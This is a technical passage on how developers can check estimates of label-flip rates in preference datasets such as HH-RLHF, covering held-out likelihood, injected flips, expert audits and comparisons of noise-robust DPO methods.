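Developers can't compare an estimated flip rate with the true rate, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. They can still test the estimate on held-out labels, add artificial flips, pay experts to re-label a sample, or check how well the trained model performs. Of these, only expert re-labeling adds information about how many of the original labels are wrong.

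### Held-out likelihood

Log loss on held-out noisy labels can show which of two methods predicts q better. However many labels the developer collects, it can't distinguish between methods that predict the same q but divide it differently into preference and noise.

Held-out labels can, however, rule out a shared flip rate that is too high. If every label flips with probability 0.1, no pair can have a q above 0.9. Suppose q is actually 0.97 for some group of pairs. The best prediction that a flip rate of 0.1 allows is 0.9, which has an average log loss of 0.171, compared with 0.135 for the correct prediction. About 140 held-out labels from these pairs are enough to detect the difference at two standard errors, provided the developer chose the group without looking at those labels. No similar test exists for a flip rate that is too low, because a flexible preference model can fit any q with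 a flip rate of zero.

### Injected flips

Researchers often test a method by flipping some labels themselves, since they then know which ones they changed. If the original labels have an unknown flip rate ε and the experimenter flips each label with probability δ, a label ends up wrong when exactly one of the two flips happens. The new rate is

ε(1 − δ) + δ(1 − ε) = ε + δ − 2εδ.

For example, adding flips at a rate of 0.2 to labels that already have a rate of 0.15 gives 0.29.

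By this formula, an estimator that returns 0.15 on the original data should return 0.29 after the injection. If it returns 0.18, something is wrong with it. But an estimator that returns 0.05 before and 0.23 after also passes, so the test checks only whether an estimator measures the change in noise correctly, not whether it gets the level right.

The anchor method can pass this test even when its assumption is false. If the true flip rate is 0.1 and the strongest clean preference in the dataset is 0.95, the method returns 0.14, as shown earlier. After extra flips are injected at a rate of 0.2, it returns 0.284, which is what the formula predicts from 0.14. The true rates are 0.10 and 0.26, so both estimates are too high.

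No analysis of the injected data can do better, because the new noisy label probability is

q′ = δ + (1 − 2δ) q.

Anyone who knows q and δ can calculate q′ without running the experiment. For q = 0.74 and δ = 0.2, q′ is 0.644. A clean preference of 0.74 with no original noise and a clean preference of 0.9 with an original flip rate of 0.2 both give this value, so the injection adds no information about ε.

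### What injection studies take for granted

Most studies that inject label flips treat the original labels as clean. Qu and colleagues, for example, set robust DPO's flip rate to the rate they had injected into HH-RLHF. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, injecting flips at 20, 30 and 40% would have produced true rates of 35, 40 and 45%. The rate given to robust DPO would then have been too low in every test, although they present it as exact.

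Existing errors also distort tests of whether a method can find flipped labels. Suppose that 15% of the original labels are wrong and the experimenter flips a random subset of all labels. About 15% of the flipped labels are now correct, and about 15% of the unflipped ones are still wrong. If the experimenter counts all flipped labels as errors and all others as clean, a detector that perfectly separates wrong labels from correct ones gets an AUROC of only about 0.85.

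Im and Li avoided HH-RLHF in their experiments for this reason. They put its existing noise at about 25 to 30% and used a different set of Anthropic data, which they considered a cleaner starting point.

Random flips are also probably easier to find than many human errors. The method of Cho and colleagues found many random flips but did no better than chance when they flipped 20% of pairs chosen for being hard. The recovery test for RE-PO also used random flips, and Xu and colleagues tied their flips to the kind of features their own method looks for.

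A harder test would add errors that the method doesn't model, such as flipping labels more often when the worse response sounds more confident. Even then, the experimenter has chosen the error pattern, and real raters may make different mistakes.

### A small expert audit

An audit can check a noise estimate by collecting new judgements about the original labels. Suppose experts review 200 randomly chosen pairs and find 30 wrong labels. The estimated error rate is then 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 20%. This is enough to reject an estimate of 5% or 25%, but not one of 12%. Halving the interval's width would take 800 pairs.

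The developer can use the same 200 pairs to test a method that gives each pair its own flip probability. Suppose the method assigns an average of 0.05 to half of the pairs and 0.25 to the other half. If it is right, the experts should find about 5 errors in the first 100 and 25 in the second. If they find 15 in each, the method has the average right, but the pairs it gave higher probabilities were mislabeled no more often than the others. The developer should record the predictions before the audit starts, so that nobody can adjust the method to fit the results.

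Experts make mistakes too. If each pair has one right answer and the experts are wrong with probability a, independently of the original raters, they disagree with the recorded label at the rate

D = ε + a − 2εa.

The injection formula applies here too, with the expert error rate a in place of the artificial flip rate. Solving for the label error rate ε gives (D − a)/(1 − 2a), where D is the share of labels the experts disagree with. If D is 15%, then ε is 15% when the experts are perfect, 11% when they are wrong 5% of the time, and 6% when they are wrong 10% of the time. Having two experts judge the same pairs independently helps estimate a. But if the experts share a bias with the original raters, such as a preference for long answers, they will approve many of the wrong labels.

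When preferences vary, even perfect experts will disagree with some correct labels. The developer could instead ask experts whether a careful person might make the recorded choice. Another option is to have a panel of experts vote on each pair, since their vote share estimates η, which can't be determined from the noisy labels. If 90% of experts prefer y_a on a group of pairs with q = 0.74, and the noise is symmetric, the noise rate must be (0.9 − 0.74)/(2 × 0.9 − 1) = 0.2. This works only if the experts want the same things as the people who labelled the dataset.

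It would also be sensible to show experts some pairs twice, since their ratings may be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* finds that inconsistent ratings are routine for the typical annotator, not limited to a few careless ones.

The choice of pairs to audit matters as much as the choice of experts. Auditing only the labels that a model has flagged measures the precision of the flagging rather than the dataset's noise rate. A developer can audit flagged pairs more heavily to find more errors, but must then weight the error rate in each group by the group's share of the dataset. Suppose a model flags 10% of a dataset, and experts find 40 errors in 100 flagged pairs and 8 in 100 unflagged pairs. The estimated overall rate is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.08 ≈ 11%, although 24% of the audited labels are wrong.

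### Audits of public datasets

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three experienced members of their lab re-label 160 random pairs from HH-RLHF, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Each person could choose either response or mark both as good or both as bad, and the majority answer became the new label. In 25% of pairs, the majority preferred the response that the original rater had rejected, and in another 25% they called both responses bad. All three gave different answers in fewer than 5% of pairs.

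Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. In one conversation, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked what else the assistant would recommend. The chosen response kept discussing board games, while the rejected one suggested other activities, such as dancing, hiking and cooking together.

With 160 pairs, the 25% figure has a 95% interval of about 18 to 32%. It also depends on which pairs we count, since at least a third of the original labels contradict the annotators if we include only pairs where they named a better response. The three annotators agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.46). Yeh and colleagues attributed 28% of the low-agreement pairs to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. Some of the disagreement with the original raters probably has the same causes, so not all of the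 25% are errors.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used language models to audit labels. They measured how much the probability a model gives a recorded label changes when the model first sees a similar pair with its label. They flagged the most extreme 5% of the HH-RLHF training pairs and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each one with the similar pair that contradicted it most. Gemini judged the flagged label to be at fault in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs. On the test data, the figures were 31.5% and 18.4%.

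Gemini also judged each random pair next to its most contradictory neighbour, so the figures for these pairs may not be true error rates. Seeing the neighbour may have made correct labels look suspicious or helped to expose real errors. The count also depends heavily on the judge. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test data. When Song and colleagues added two other language models, at least two of the three confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38.

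*Wait, that's not an option* (2024) gives a higher figure for HH-RLHF. Three annotators checked 50 examples from a filtered part of the dataset and found that over 40% of the chosen answers were incorrect. This doesn't mean that over 40% of the preferences were wrong, because the rejected answers may have been just as bad or worse.

Estimates for this dataset therefore run from about 15% to 40%, partly because they count different things. Im and Li state that HH-RLHF has more than 25% noise, citing the audit of 160 pairs and a second source that found noisy pairs with an ensemble of reward models. For UltraFeedback, the 22.9% from Cho and colleagues comes from comparing a reward model with labels based on AI ratings, not from an expert audit.

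### Comparing methods across datasets

Without an audit, developers often judge a noise-correction method by the model it produces. Cho and colleagues ran one of the broader comparisons of this kind. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar and ORPO-mix, two preference datasets that they regard as comparatively clean. Each number is the percentage win rate against a model trained with plain DPO on the same data, as judged by a reward model and averaged over three benchmarks.

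| Method | Nectar, no flips | Nectar, 30% flips | ORPO-mix, no flips | ORPO-mix, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 69.5 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 68.7 |
| RE-PO | 46.0 | 55.1 | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Dr.DPO | 46.2 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| rDPO | 48.3 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 41.5 |

ROPO is close to the best method on Nectar with 30% flips and by far the worst without flips. This may be because it removes a fixed share of the data, which does more harm when most labels are correct. But ROPO did about as well as DPO on ORPO-mix without flips, so this can't be the whole explanation. The win rates also rise with noise partly because the DPO model they are measured against gets worse.

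The ranking of methods changes between datasets even without injected flips. Averaged over the models tested, rDPO was the worst of six methods on UltraFeedback, at 45.4%, and the best on HH-Golden, at 78.9%. ROPO was second on UltraFeedback, at 59.6%, and last on HH-Golden, at 39.0%. The paper cited for rDPO is about length bias, so these results may not apply to robust DPO. To pick a method from such rankings, a developer would need to know which dataset their own most resembles, and that depends partly on the unknown noise.

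PLC-DPO has the best average over all the datasets, but it is Cho and colleagues' own method. They used one fixed recipe throughout, which is better than tuning it for each benchmark. Still, its average win rate on three benchmarks ranged from 52.9 to 64.4% when they changed one setting at a time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, its lead over ROPO also depends on the benchmark. It led 61.3 to 55.0% on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, but only 56.8 to 56.5% on 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.

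Results also vary between training runs. Cho and colleagues trained plain DPO with three random seeds and compared all three models with the one from the first seed. The average win rate on Vicuna was 41.3%, but it should have been close to 50% if the seed made little difference.

### Why a higher win rate doesn't validate the estimate

Correcting for noise changes the size of the margins, but changing β can have a similar effect on the language model. In the running example, DPO learns a margin of 1.05 and an accurate correction learns 2.20. The margin is β times a difference in log-ratios, so with β = 0.1, the difference is 10.5 for DPO and 22.0 for the corrected method. Plain DPO with β = 0.048 would also reach about 22 on this pair. If a corrected model beats DPO at the same β, the reason may be that β was too high for DPO, and even a correction based on an overestimated flip rate could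 beat it. A fairer test would tune β separately for each method.

Changing labels can raise the win rate for similar reasons. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped every label that its model disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. When it trained with DPO on the flipped labels instead of the originals, the win rate against the model before preference training rose from 51.0 to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4 to 60.2% on TL;DR. The paper concluded that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled, and used the flipped labels as the ground truth in all its experiments.

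A higher win rate after flipping the labels a model disagrees with may mean those labels were wrong, but it could also occur without any errors. If 74% of people prefer y_a and every label is correct, a good model disagrees with the other 26%. Flipping those labels makes the preference look unanimous and increases the learned margin. If the judge shares the majority's taste, the win rate may well go up, even though every flip replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

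Song and colleagues provide more direct evidence that performance can improve without an accurate list of errors. They trained one model after repairing the labels that a check using Gemini had confirmed as wrong, and another after deleting 8,344 flagged pairs. The check had found no error in 4,969 of the deleted pairs, so by that check about 60% of the deletions were unnecessary. On test data with repaired labels, the first model was 69.77% accurate and the second 69.71%, compared with 69.18% for a model trained on the original data. Each figure comes from a single training run, so even the gain over the original data is uncertain.

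The generalisation analysis by Im and Li helps to explain why performance says so little about the noise rate. They assume that the examples form two groups in the model's embedding space, one for each clean label. Let d be the number of embedding dimensions and γ a measure of how tightly each group clusters. After a limited number of training steps, the share of new examples that the model gets wrong is at most

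c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where c is a constant. The bound doesn't contain ε. It applies with high probability to every flip rate up to a limit that approaches ½ as the dataset grows, provided that the two groups are far enough apart. A model can therefore be almost equally accurate with 10% or 30% of labels flipped.

When the groups are less distinct, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), where ε is the flip rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving γ quadruples this quantity, as does raising the flip rate from 0 to 0.25. Poor accuracy can therefore come from noisy labels or from preferences that are hard for the model to tell apart.

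Im and Li found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about AI behaviour, with up to 50% of labels flipped. The average embeddings for the two labels were 18.3 apart in the first set and 5.1 apart in the second. Accuracy stayed high up to higher noise levels in the first set. The distance also depends on the model. For the second set, it was 3.3 with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 with an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller model was also less robust to the same flips.

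They suggest measuring this distance before training and, if it is small, using a robust method such as Dr.DPO. The measurement could help a developer predict how much damage a given amount of noise would do, but the developer would still have to estimate the amount. Their theory covers ordinary losses such as DPO's, and they leave the noise-robust versions to future work.
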